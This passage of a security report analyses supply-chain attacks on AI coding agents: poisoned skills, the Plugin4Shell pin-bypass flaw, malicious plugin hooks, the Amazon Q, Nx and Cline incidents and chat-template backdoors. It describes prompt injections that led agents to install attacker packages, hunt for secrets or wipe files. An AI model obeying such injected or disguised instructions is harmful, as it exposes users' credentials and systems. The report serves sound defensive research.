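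Even so, the result is far below Koi's 11.9 per cent for ClawHub. The studies covered different registries, and ClawHavoc had barely begun when Liu and colleagues collected their sample. Their method might also miss some ClawHavoc skills, because a skill that prompts a person to install malware may do nothing suspicious in a container with no person present.

The antivirus company ESET scanned nearly 900,000 unique skills from March 2026 and found over 3,000 malicious ones, or about 0.3 per cent, according to Live in the Future. Malicious skills thus seem to be rare overall, but a determined group can quickly fill a noticeable part of one registry. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that, according to ESET's researchers, the problem is also growing.

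Liu and colleagues identified 632 flaws in the 157 malicious skills. The main instruction file contained 84.2 per cent of the flaws, and executable code only 8.5 per cent. However, the most common flaw, at 25.2 per cent, was downloading and running a script from elsewhere, which lets an attacker put only a setup step in the instruction file and keep the malicious code on another server.

The researchers also identified two main strategies. They labelled 110 of the skills "Data Thieves", which used outside scripts and often stole credentials. Another 16 were "Agent Hijackers", which injected instructions meant to override the agent's rules and used no outside scripts. Eight skills did both.

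One person or group produced 54.1 per cent of the malicious skills, using a template to impersonate 85 brands. The documentation said that credentials would never leave the user's machine, but its setup steps installed code from an outside server. After the researchers reported their findings, the registries removed 147 of the 157 malicious skills within 30 days.

### How often agents run harmful examples

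Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, tested what agents do after loading a malicious skill, which counts of such skills do not show. They put harmful code into the examples and configuration templates in the skills' documentation, without any instruction to do harm. A coding agent tends to treat such examples as the recommended way to do a task. It copies the example into its own program and runs it, including the attacker's code.

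The researchers wrote 81 skills by hand to cover 15 types of attack, such as stealing credentials or changing where a computer gets its software. They then used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate variants until they had 1,070 skills. The model first swapped one attack for another within an existing skill, and later added disguises, such as presenting data theft as a compliance check or suppressing error messages so that a failed attempt left no sign. Of the final skills, 47.5 per cent tampered with the supply of software packages.

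Qu and colleagues tested all 1,070 skills on eight combinations of coding agent and model, each time asking the agent to process a file using the skill. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify whether the agent had refused, written harmful code or run it, and two experts checked a tenth of the classifications. The researchers repeated each apparently successful attack at least three times and kept those that succeeded in most repeats.

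| Agent | Model | Wrote or ran harmful code | Ran it | Trials with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
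| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

The percentages are shares of all 1,070 trials, including those that crashed or timed out. Counting those trials makes Codex look safer than it was. Codex had the lowest rate in the third column, but it wrote or ran harmful code in 29.7 per cent of the 417 trials it completed, and ran it in 9.8 per cent. MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands ran the code in 71.8 per cent of its completed trials.

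For comparison, the researchers tried plain written instructions to carry out the same attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code followed none of them, but it ran 25 of the 1,070 disguised examples. Of those 25, 18 tampered with configuration or the supply of packages, which can look like routine setup work. Only one skill got all three models in Claude Code to run its code, a short script that added an attacker's server to Python's package sources.

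The model's own refusal was the main obstacle in several combinations of model and agent software. In Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the model refused or the software blocked the attack in 85.9 per cent of trials. GLM-4.7 ran harmful code in 2.4 per cent of trials in Claude Code and 27.1 per cent in OpenHands, which had no comparable checks of its own at the time. The two agents differ in other ways too, so the missing checks may not explain the whole gap.

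Qu and colleagues conclude that these checks are nearly redundant for a strongly trained model, because only five of the skills that Sonnet refused in Claude Code ran in OpenHands. But Sonnet ran harmful code 115 times in OpenHands and only 25 times in Claude Code. Most of the extra cases must have involved skills for which Sonnet wrote the harmful code in Claude Code but didn't run it. The agent software therefore seems to matter for Sonnet as well, by affecting whether it runs the harmful code it writes.

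The static scanner SkillScan caught 90.7 per cent of the skills. It missed 99, and 27 of these also got past a model's refusals. Using several models might help, since only 17 skills led all three models in Claude Code to write or run harmful code. The researchers calculated that number from separate tests and didn't build a system in which models check each other's work.

The developers of OpenHands responded by adding a warning to the system prompt that content from a code repository is untrusted. All three attacks the researchers had shown them then failed, though three is a very small number. Codex's sandbox, which limits where the agent can write files, was less useful because the attack only needed to change configuration files inside the project, where writing is allowed. These files remain after the session and can cause later installations to fetch the attacker's software. The vendors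 confirmed four vulnerabilities and fixed two.

The experiment assumes the user's agent has already loaded the poisoned skill. In practice, an attacker must first get people to install the skill, and the agent must then choose it over others.

### How far malicious skills have spread

In August 2026 the security company Zenity reported an attack campaign on skills.sh, a registry run by the web company Vercel. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. The copies were harmless until they had gained a good number of installs. The attackers then added instructions for agents to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and to send them out.

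One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. Like the download counts for postmark-mcp, this total includes repeat installs and presumably some from when the skills were still harmless. Zenity stressed that the figure is not a count of unique users and could not say how many people had fallen victim.

Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty package names that somebody appeared to be holding for future attacks. Within 12 hours, Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills Zenity had identified, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. Copies on users' machines and in other repositories remain until someone deletes them. Zenity sells security for AI agents and used its report to promote a free tool for testing skills.

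AIR, the company that later disclosed TrojanPony, measured reach by planting a skill of its own. The skill, called brand-landingpage, claimed to build web pages with Stitch, a design tool from Google. AIR's experiment, as The Hacker News (2026) describes it, went as follows:

1. AIR proposed the skill to a marketplace repository that had about 36,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so it appeared to share the repository's good reputation.
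2. The company advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.
3. The skill told agents to set up Stitch by following documentation on an outside website, which AIR controlled. At first the link led to Google's real documentation, and every scanner that AIR tried rated the skill safe.
4. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link. The new page told agents to download and run a script.
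5. The script emailed the user's address to AIR and did nothing else.

AIR says it reached over 26,000 agents, which it counted from the emails. If the figure is right, it is stronger evidence than an install count, because each email means an agent ran the script. But nobody outside the company has confirmed it. In the same report, AIR promoted a managed marketplace for skills that it was about to launch. Its later claim to have "seized control" of these agents goes beyond what the script did, although a criminal could have used the same access to read files or enter internal systems.

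Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the skill on GitHub, where it was still available three months after AIR published its report. The file contained no malicious code. Its instructions were to treat the linked documentation as authoritative, install whatever was missing and avoid troubling the user with technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author might write the same instructions for a new tool. Only the address in the link was wrong, and a user would need to know where Google keeps Stitch's documentation to notice.

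The attack began with an injected instruction on the outside page and ended with ordinary code. Anthropic's documentation already warned that skills which fetch outside pages are risky, because the pages can change after review. Scanners can also be evaded more directly: three weeks before AIR's report, Trail of Bits got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh.

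AIR's second study, SkillJacking, concerned existing skills that other people had written and that were already in use. Many registries list a skill by pointing to its author's GitHub repository, so whoever gains control of the repository can change what users receive. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, a later report that summarises the study, gives figures of 925 skills hijacked this way and 134,000 agents affected. It does not explain how AIR arrived at the second figure. The planted skill had sent back an email for each agent, but the report mentions no comparable signal for the hijacked skills. The 134,000 may therefore include agents that had one of the skills installed but never ran anything harmful.

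Pinning each installation to a reviewed version should protect users when a repository changes hands, provided the agent installs that version. AIR later showed that it might not. Pinning would not have protected users from the planted skill, because AIR changed only the linked page.

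## Plugin4Shell: when a reviewed plugin is replaced after approval

A plugin marketplace for coding agents is essentially a catalogue file. Like many skill registries, it often points to repositories that plugin authors control. Version pinning is the usual way to stop the code from changing after review.

Git, the software that manages these repositories, saves each version of a project as a commit with a 40-character identifier. It calculates the identifier from the files and the project's history, so any change to the code produces a different one. A marketplace can review a plugin at one commit and pin the plugin to it by recording that commit's identifier in its catalogue. Every user should then receive exactly the code the reviewers read, even if the author later changes the repository. GitHub's documentation for the command-line version of Copilot, its coding assistant, describes pinned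 plugins as immune to such changes.

### How agents installed the wrong code

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw called Plugin4Shell in four coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. AIR found that the agents requested the pinned commit but never checked which commit they received.

The request could go wrong because Git accepts names as well as identifiers. A repository's owner can create branches (separate lines of development) with almost any name. In Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, a branch name that looked like the pinned identifier made the request ambiguous, and Git selected the branch, which could contain any code. Because the command succeeded, the agent treated the plugin as installed at the pinned commit. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit first, but a similar confusion over names in the next step could replace it.

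The replacement plugin is ordinary malicious code and doesn't need the model to obey an injected instruction. Like any plugin, it has the same access as the person using the agent, so it could read that person's files and credentials or reach their employer's internal systems.

### What the attacker must control

The attacker must control the plugin's repository but doesn't need access to the marketplace or the victim's computer. The attacker could be the plugin's author, someone who has stolen a maintainer's account, or a new owner of the repository.

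AIR acknowledges that GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit identifiers. The attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot therefore works only with plugins hosted elsewhere, such as on Bitbucket or a company's own Git server. These agents officially support such hosts. GitHub's rule does not protect Gemini CLI, because the attack on it uses a branch name that doesn't look like a commit identifier.

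AIR calls the attack "zero-click", meaning that the victim doesn't have to do anything when it happens. But somebody must have installed the plugin beforehand. The attack then relies on automatic plugin updates, which Claude Code and Codex switch on by default:

1. The attacker submits a harmless plugin. The marketplace reviews and pins it, and users install it.
2. The attacker publishes a harmless update, and the marketplace pins the new commit.
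3. The attacker creates the misleading branch and puts malicious code in it.
4. At the next automatic update, the agent requests the new commit and installs the malicious code instead.

Switching off automatic updates removes the zero-click route, but a user who updates the plugin by hand can still receive the wrong code.

The millions of affected agents in AIR's headline reflect how widely people use the flawed software. Far fewer agents were necessarily at risk. For three of the four products, the number at risk depends on how many people had plugins from outside GitHub.

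### Which products have a fix

According to The Hacker News, none of the four vendors had published a security advisory by 18 September, and the flaw had no CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. The version numbers below therefore come from AIR's disclosure. Users should treat earlier versions as vulnerable.

| Product | First fixed version | Status in late September 2026 |
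|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None | AIR reported no fix |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would not fix the flaw |

AIR had found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June, so the two fixes were available well before the public announcement. OpenAI listed the new check in its change log. None of the nine changes in Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.179 concerns plugin pins, so a customer who read the notes would have seen no reason to update quickly.

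GitHub responded, correctly, that its platform blocks the misleading branch names. But Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, and GitHub's response doesn't address the missing check in Copilot itself. In November, GitHub added a setting that lets administrators require Copilot's skills, hooks and MCP servers to come through plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. The setting gives companies more control over what employees add, but it doesn't check whether a plugin matches its pin.

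Google had been moving consumers from Gemini CLI to a successor, Antigravity CLI. In the Japanese news report *Claude Code・Codex・GitHub Copilot・Gemini CLIに0クリックRCE「Plugin4Shell」 プラグイン更新のSHA固定を回避*, 三村 (2026) writes that enterprise customers can continue to use Gemini CLI. 三村 also found no public report of a real attack using the flaw, although AIR had demonstrated the attack on all four products.

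### Whether this was the first such vulnerability

AIR describes Plugin4Shell as the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem. It argues that earlier security work targeted models or agents, whereas this flaw affects how add-ons are distributed.

The claim is too broad. Criminals had already distributed malicious components through npm (postmark-mcp) and ClawHub (ClawHavoc). Even if AIR meant only vulnerabilities and not attacks, its own SkillJacking study had already exploited a weakness in how registries distribute skills.

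Earlier software flaws also let third-party components run code. JFrog disclosed one in mcp-remote in July 2025. Tenable (2026) reported another to Anthropic on 12 February 2026, this one in a tool that runs Claude Code automatically on GitHub. An outsider could include a file defining an MCP server in a proposed change to a project. When an authorised user triggered the tool on that proposal, the tool started the server without asking for approval. The server could then run commands and read all the secrets available to the automated job. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.78 of the tool. Like Plugin4Shell, the flaw let attackers run ordinary malicious code, with credentials as a likely target.

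A narrower version of AIR's claim is more plausible. None of these earlier cases involved a failure to verify pinned plugins, and it is striking that four competing products made the same mistake. AIR also used the disclosure to promote its own marketplace and filter, saying customers who used them were unaffected.

### Updates that add hooks

A malicious update can also arrive through the normal update process, without any confusion over commits. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies updates that add hooks to a plugin. A hook is a setting that makes the agent software run a command when an event occurs, such as the start of a session, a tool call or a change to a file. Developers use hooks for routine work such as enforcing company rules or keeping logs. The agent software runs the command directly, so the model doesn't choose it and may not see it.

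In the researchers' example, an update to an approved test plugin added three hooks, and Claude Code loaded them without notifying the user or asking for new approval. The user's approval of a harmless plugin therefore also covered commands added later.

The researchers built a tool called HookPry to test this on a larger scale. They wrote 40 attacks with ten aims, including stealing credentials, altering source code and spreading to neighbouring projects. They ran each attack on 25 combinations of agent software and model, making 1,000 runs, in temporary environments with fake data. A run counted as a success only if checks outside the agent confirmed every intended effect.

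The attacks succeeded in 770 runs and partly succeeded in another 34. The agent software did not explicitly block any of them. Results varied considerably between the seven agents:

| Agent | All attacks | Credential theft | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 92.5% | 95.2% | 91.7% |
| WorkBuddy | 90.8% | 90.5% | 100.0% |
| OpenCode | 90.6% | 96.4% | 100.0% |
| OpenClaw | 81.9% | 100.0% | 6.2% |
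| OpenHarness | 71.7% | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| Codex CLI | 65.0% | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 60.7% | 6.2% |

The attack's overall success rate was the same with every model in Codex CLI and hardly changed between models in Claude Code. In OpenHarness, it ranged from 62.5 per cent with GitHub Copilot as the model service to 85.0 per cent with Kimi-K2.6. Some hooks fire only when the model uses a tool, so a model that uses tools less often can prevent an attack by accident, but the model cannot refuse once the event that triggers a hook has occurred.

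Restrictions on what a hook's command may do were more useful. Averaged across the agents, 41.7 per cent of attacks that tried to set up remote control of the computer succeeded, as did 55.3 per cent of those that sought persistence. Li and colleagues attribute these lower rates to limits on network and file access. But attacks that hijacked computing power or loosened the agent's own permission settings succeeded more than 93 per cent of the time.

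To compare hooks with prompt injection, the researchers ran 50 tool-poisoning cases from the MCPTox benchmark in Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When a hook carried out the attack directly, it succeeded in 46 cases. When the hook only gave the model the malicious text and left it to call the tool, the attack succeeded in 28. The researchers attribute the gap to the model's role in the second version, but this is only part of the reason, because the hook never fired in 12 of the 22 failures. When it did fire, the injected text worked in 28 of 38 cases (74 per cent).

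Scanners missed many of the malicious hooks. The researchers prepared 40 malicious plugins and 40 harmless ones. Microsoft Defender, an antivirus program, detected none of the malicious ones. Semgrep, a code scanner, found 19 using five general rules, and eight rules that the researchers wrote specifically for hooks found 20. Together, the three caught 21. None raised a false alarm, but the harmless plugins were simple artificial examples, so this may not hold for real ones. The researchers did not test commercial scanners designed for agent plugins.

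All these success rates apply only to cases where the victim has installed the plugin and received the malicious update. The researchers did not measure how often either happens, and they describe no real victims. When they wrote the paper, they had informed the vendors of the affected agents and were waiting for replies.

### Checks that restore the guarantee

To prevent Plugin4Shell, after downloading a plugin and before running any of it, the agent needs to compare the commit on disk with the pinned commit and stop if they differ. This check takes about one line of code.

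A marketplace cannot fully make up for a missing check in the agent. It could accept only plugins from hosts that reject misleading branch names, but this would exclude hosts that the agents support and would not protect Gemini CLI. Companies that still use an unfixed agent can at least restrict who may add marketplaces and check which hosts their plugins' repositories are on.

Even when the agent verifies the pin, an update with a malicious hook will reach every user if reviewers approve it or the marketplace pins it without reading it. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that agents ask for separate approval of each changed hook and give its command only the access it needs. By their analysis, the attack fails completely if a new hook cannot inherit the plugin's earlier approval. They inferred this from how the attack works and did not test whether users would refuse the new hook when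 asked.

Pinning also covers only the files in the commit. Red Hat (2026) points out that a plugin can connect the agent to a remote MCP server, whose owner can alter its responses without changing the plugin's repository. The agent could then receive new instructions even though the pin and the files were still correct. Comparing commits cannot detect this, so the application has to check the server's tool descriptions for changes and limit what the agent may do with the responses.

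Red Hat also warns against referring to a component by branch name. If an automated job uses a GitHub action (a reusable component for GitHub's automation system) from the main branch, it runs whatever code is on that branch at the time. Pinning the action to a specific commit prevents this, but security fixes then do not arrive until somebody reviews a newer version and updates the pin.

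## Coding assistants turned against their users: Amazon Q, Nx and Cline

Most software passes through a build system on its way from a repository to its users. Some of the system's automated jobs check what outsiders submit, such as pull requests and bug reports. Others package and publish the software, using credentials that outsiders should never be able to reach. In three incidents between July 2025 and February 2026, attackers moved laterally within the software production process, starting with a job that handled outsiders' submissions and eventually changing an official release of a popular developer tool.

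### Amazon Q: a prompt in an official release

Amazon Q is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that many people use through an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. On 17 July 2025, AWS released version 1.84.0 of the extension containing an outsider's prompt. The prompt instructed the assistant to delete files and settings until the computer was close to its factory state, and then to delete resources in the user's AWS account.

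The attacker got in through CodeBuild, AWS's build service. According to AWS's *Memory Dump Issue in AWS CodeBuild* (2025), a build job runs whatever code a contributor has submitted, and the attacker used this to search the build machine's memory and find the token that CodeBuild used to access the repository. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) adds that this token had broader rights than it should have. The attacker used it to commit code to the repository, and AWS's release process then automatically included that code in the release.

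Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* (2025) traces the individual changes (times in UTC):

- **13 July, 20:10:** The attacker puts the prompt in a file that looks like a backup of part of the extension.
- **13 July, 20:30:** The attacker changes the packaging script so that it replaces a genuine source file with the "backup". The script does this only in production builds, which keeps the change out of tests.
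- **17 July, 20:29:** AWS releases version 1.84.0.
- **18 July, 23:21:** A new pull request removes the change to the packaging script.
- **19 July, 03:58:** AWS releases version 1.85.0, without the malicious code.
- **23 July:** The incident becomes public through 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*.

The replaced source file contained ordinary code meant to start Amazon Q's command-line version with approval prompts switched off and give it the attacker's text to act on. The model would have received the text as a request from its user, so even a model that perfectly distinguished users from tools would have had no reason to distrust the source. It could have refused only because of what the request asked for.

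AWS found that a syntax error had prevented the code from running, and said that no customer resources were affected. The attacker told 404 Media that the prompt was deliberately defective and was meant as a warning to expose Amazon's "security theater". That may be true, but the only evidence for it is the attacker's own statement. Either way, none of AWS's defences stopped the prompt, and someone with the same access could have shipped working malware that didn't need an AI model.

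Nobody has published the number of people who installed version 1.84.0. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) gives a figure of 964,000, but that is the total for all installations since the extension first appeared. Version 1.84.0 was the latest release for about 31 hours. AWS's first notice mentioned only an attempted code change. Two days later, AWS confirmed that the malicious code had reached customers and told them to remove that version.

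The attacker claimed that AWS gave them administrator credentials after they submitted a pull request, but this remains unconfirmed. Zenity Labs dates the pull request to late June. A search of public GitHub records found no activity in the repository that month from the account that later planted the prompt, so the attacker may have used a different account.

AWS now strongly advises against automatically building pull requests from untrusted contributors. In January 2026, AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) disclosed that filters meant to restrict builds to trusted people were too loose on four of the company's own repositories. An outsider who obtained a suitable account number could have gained administrative rights.

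### Nx: malware that asked the victim's AI for help

Nx is a tool for building and testing software, with 4.6 million weekly downloads on npm according to Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. The company behind it published a detailed advisory, which OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) reproduces. Its main events were as follows (US Eastern time):

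- **21 August 2025:** The Nx team adds an automated job that checks the titles of pull requests. Six hours later, the security researcher Adnan Khan warns on X that outsiders can use it to run commands.
- **22 August:** The team removes the job from the main branch.
- **24 August:** An attacker triggers a copy of the job that has survived on an outdated branch, and steals the token for publishing Nx on npm.
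- **26 August, 18:32:** The attacker publishes the first malicious packages. Eight malicious versions of the main package appear within about two hours.
- **26 August, 22:44:** npm removes all eight. Two related packages stay up until the next morning.

The attacker got in without using a language model. The job inserted each pull request's title into a command, and the build machine executed any further commands the title contained, much as in SQL injection. The team had not expected serious harm because the job had no access to the npm token. But the job had a GitHub token that could start other jobs. The attacker used that token to run an altered version of the publishing job, which sent the npm token to an outside address.

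The malicious packages contained a script that ran on installation. It collected access tokens and other credentials and uploaded them to a public repository it created in the victim's GitHub account. It also tried to make the computer shut down whenever the user opened a terminal.

Some victims had never chosen to install Nx. They had Nx Console, a Visual Studio Code extension that installed the latest version of Nx just to check its version number. If they opened the editor while the latest version was malicious, the malware ran.

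The script also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the assistant with permission checks disabled and asked for a list of files likely to contain secrets. As with Amazon Q, malicious code passed the model a prompt in the user's place, but this time the code worked and an assistant carried out the search.

The assistants did not reliably carry out the attacker's instructions. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that about half the victims had at least one of them installed, though some were not set up properly. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of Gemini's attempts failed because the program could read only the current project's folder. Other searches covered only Nx's own folder and found nothing sensitive. The attacker rewrote the prompt during the attack, and one version that described the search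 as authorised security testing led to refusals.

Wiz, a cloud security company, concluded that AI helped to steal data in under a quarter of cases. GitGuardian (2025), which specialises in finding leaked credentials, found that an assistant had written the requested list on 95 of 366 systems (26 per cent). This is slightly higher than Wiz's figure, but a list does not necessarily contain anything useful. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files stolen this way.

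Ordinary code caused most of the damage. GitGuardian found 2,349 different secrets in 1,079 of the public repositories, and about half still worked when it checked. Wiz counted more than 1,700 users whose secrets had leaked. More computers were infected than these counts reflect, because the script uploaded data only if it could use GitHub's command-line program on the victim's machine.

### What the attackers did with the stolen tokens

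GitHub soon took down the repositories, but that did not revoke the credentials in them. Wiz found that almost 90 per cent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later. GitHub eventually revoked most of them, leaving about 5 per cent still working.

By then, attackers had used stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts and GitGuardian counted 10,767, but neither explains the difference. GitGuardian found another 82,901 secrets in these repositories, 11,168 of them valid. A further wave, which began on 31 August, exposed more than 500 repositories belonging to one organisation.

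The worst documented case appears in Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026). An employee of an unnamed company opened an editor with Nx Console, and the malware stole their GitHub token. A group that Google tracks as UNC6426 then moved from the employee's account to the company's cloud systems:

1. Two days after the infection, the group searched the company's GitHub account and found credentials for a service account, which automated jobs use instead of a person's login.
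2. On the third day, it used this account to request temporary AWS credentials. AWS granted them because the company had configured it to trust jobs from its GitHub account.
3. The temporary credentials allowed the group to create new roles, so it created one with full administrator rights.
4. The group accessed stored files, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's internal repositories public.

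The group went from the stolen token to administrator rights in less than 72 hours. Google treats the group as separate from whoever compromised Nx, which is plausible because anyone could have copied the tokens while they were public.

Google says in its summary that language models automated the theft of credentials in this case, but its detailed account describes only an attempt to search the computer with an AI tool. The malware collected GitHub tokens with ordinary code, so the break-in would probably have succeeded without AI.

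### Cline: from an issue title to an unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant, available as an editor extension and as a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up an AI agent based on Claude to respond to GitHub issues, which users open to report bugs and request features. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run commands on the build machine while handling it.

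Adnan Khan, who had warned about Nx in August, discovered the risk and reported it to Cline on 1 January 2026. *Clinejection* (2026) describes his test on a copy of Cline's repository, in which an issue title told the agent to install a supposed helper package before continuing its work. The agent did so in every attempt. Installing the package ran a script with commands Khan had chosen, and the agent had no opportunity to inspect the script first.

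Developers routinely install packages, which may be why Claude complied here more readily than when the Nx malware prompted it to search for secrets. Qu and colleagues similarly found that, among attacks delivered through skills, those disguised as routine setup were the most likely to get past Claude.

The agent's job couldn't publish anything or change Cline's code. But it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. Khan explained how an attacker could use the cache to reach that job:

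1. The attacker's commands fill the cache with junk until GitHub discards the genuine files.
2. They then save altered files under the names that the nightly job expects.
3. The nightly job loads these files and runs the attacker's code, which copies the publishing tokens.

Khan did not carry out these steps against Cline. The tokens for nightly versions could also publish ordinary releases, so an attacker who stole them could have sent an update to all of Cline's users.

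Someone else did attack Cline, as Michael Bargury (2026) found in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, used an AI agent to help reconstruct the events from public GitHub records. Together with Khan's and Cline's accounts, they give this sequence:

- **28 January 2026:** An unknown person opens an issue in Cline's real repository, with a title copied from Khan's tests. They close it about five minutes later.
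- **31 January to 3 February:** Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests somebody has tampered with the cache.
- **9 February:** Khan publishes the flaw after Cline has failed to respond to the report and three follow-ups. Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials, but deletes the wrong npm token.
- **10 February:** An anonymous person emails Khan, claiming to have working credentials for Cline. Khan passes this on, and Cline replies the next day that it has revoked all the old tokens.
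- **17 February, 11:26 UTC:** Somebody uses the surviving npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program.
- **17 February, 19:23 UTC:** Cline publishes a corrected version, and soon afterwards revokes the right token.

The attacker could copy Khan's method before its publication because Khan had run the tests in a public repository. On 17 February, the attacker used a token stolen earlier. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) wrongly states that the attacker exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it, when Cline had removed the vulnerable agent on the day of disclosure.

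The link between the January issue and the stolen token is still an inference. Bargury recovered the issue's title but not the script that the agent was supposed to run, because the attacker had deleted the script. Khan calls the issue-handling agent the most obvious way in, without claiming certainty. The copied title, the failed release jobs and the later use of the token make this route very likely.

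The only change in version 2.3.0 from the previous release was that installing it also installed OpenClaw, the AI assistant whose skill registry criminals had filled with malware a few weeks earlier. An ordinary installation script installed a genuine copy of OpenClaw, so the attack didn't need an injected instruction to work on users' machines. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports roughly 4,000 downloads in eight hours, though, as with other packages, the number of people affected may be lower.

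Cline stressed that OpenClaw is legitimate software and that the impact was low. Bargury objected to the low severity rating because the attacker could have published anything. The attacker may have chosen something harmless to demonstrate the flaw. A day earlier, the same account had tried a different attack on a repository that another company, New Relic, had set up for people to test.

The command-line program was also a much smaller target than Cline's editor extension, which had reached 5 million installations. Cline successfully replaced the extension's publishing tokens on 9 February and found no unauthorised versions of it. If the attacker stole those tokens in the same break-in, they had several days to use them.

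### Moving from repository to build system to users

The three attacks took different routes to similar positions:

| | Amazon Q | Nx | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Code in a pull request | Commands in a pull request's title | Probably instructions in an issue's title |
| Credential used to change the release | Repository token | npm token | npm token |
| What users received | Code that passed a prompt to their assistant | Credential-stealing code, plus prompts | An unrequested copy of OpenClaw |
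| Time before removal or replacement | 31 hours | 4 hours for the main package | 8 hours |

Only Cline's attacker appears to have needed prompt injection to get in. The Amazon Q and Nx attackers exploited build systems that would have been just as vulnerable if the products had nothing to do with AI. Giving an agent a command line adds another way into such systems, and an easy one, because the attacker only has to write a sentence that persuades the agent.

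The jobs that handled outsiders' submissions at Nx and Cline had no publishing tokens, but they were dangerous because they could affect the jobs that had them. Nx's could start its publishing job, and Cline's shared a cache with its publishing job. A developer who checks only which secrets each job can read would miss both risks.

Nx and Cline also both tried to fix the problem before the malicious releases, but their fixes were incomplete. Nx removed the vulnerable job from the main branch but not from older branches. Cline relied on a management page that showed no active tokens, although the stolen token still worked. Cline now tests whether a revoked credential has stopped working.

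Some packages carry provenance, a signed record of the source code and build job that produced them. The malicious Nx packages had none, because the attacker had published them directly with the stolen token. The missing provenance helped the Nx team recognise them as fakes, but Strumpflohner (2025) points out in *S1ngularity* that npm still allowed people to install them. Provenance would have been less useful against the Amazon Q attack, because AWS's own release process built the malicious version from AWS's own repository, so the record would have been accurate.

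Nx and Cline have since stopped using long-lived npm tokens, which attackers could steal. npm now accepts their releases only from an approved build job. An attacker who takes over that job could still publish a release, so Cline also removed shared caches from its publishing jobs, and Nx requires a person to approve each release.

Users who waited two days before installing new versions would have avoided all three releases. Nx Console users could not rely on such a delay, because the extension fetched the newest version of Nx automatically.

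## Open-weight models with poisoned chat templates

The attackers in the Amazon Q, Nx and Cline cases changed software that surrounds a language model. An attacker can also alter the model file without changing the trained weights, most easily by editing the chat template.

### How a template changes a model's answers

Before each answer, the chat template turns the conversation into the exact text that the model reads. Most template authors use Jinja2, a general-purpose templating language. Its conditions and loops support features such as tool calls and reasoning modes, but an author can also use them to add text to the model's input.

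As a harmless example, somebody could add a rule to the template that inserts the sentence "Give all quantities in grams" at the start whenever the user's latest message contains the word "recipe". A user who asks for a pancake recipe would get the quantities in grams. A user who asks about train times would get the same answer as before, because the model would read the same text. The rule changes the model's answers only by changing the text it reads, and the weights stay the same.

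Fogel and colleagues define the attack formally. Let m be the conversation and T(m) the text that the original template makes from it. The altered template T′ has a trigger τ and a hidden instruction π:

- T′(m) = prepend(π, T(m)) if the user's latest message contains τ
- T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

"Prepend" means π goes in as system text at the beginning, ahead of the operator's system prompt. In the example, τ is "recipe" and π is the sentence about grams. The comparison ignores case and finds the trigger inside longer words, so "Recipes" would count.

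The second line of the definition means that nobody can discover the backdoor by testing the model with other questions. An attacker who trains a backdoor into the weights can't be sure of this. But anyone who reads the template can find the added rule. In the study it took up fewer than ten lines, in templates that may run to hundreds.

### From one demonstration to 18 models

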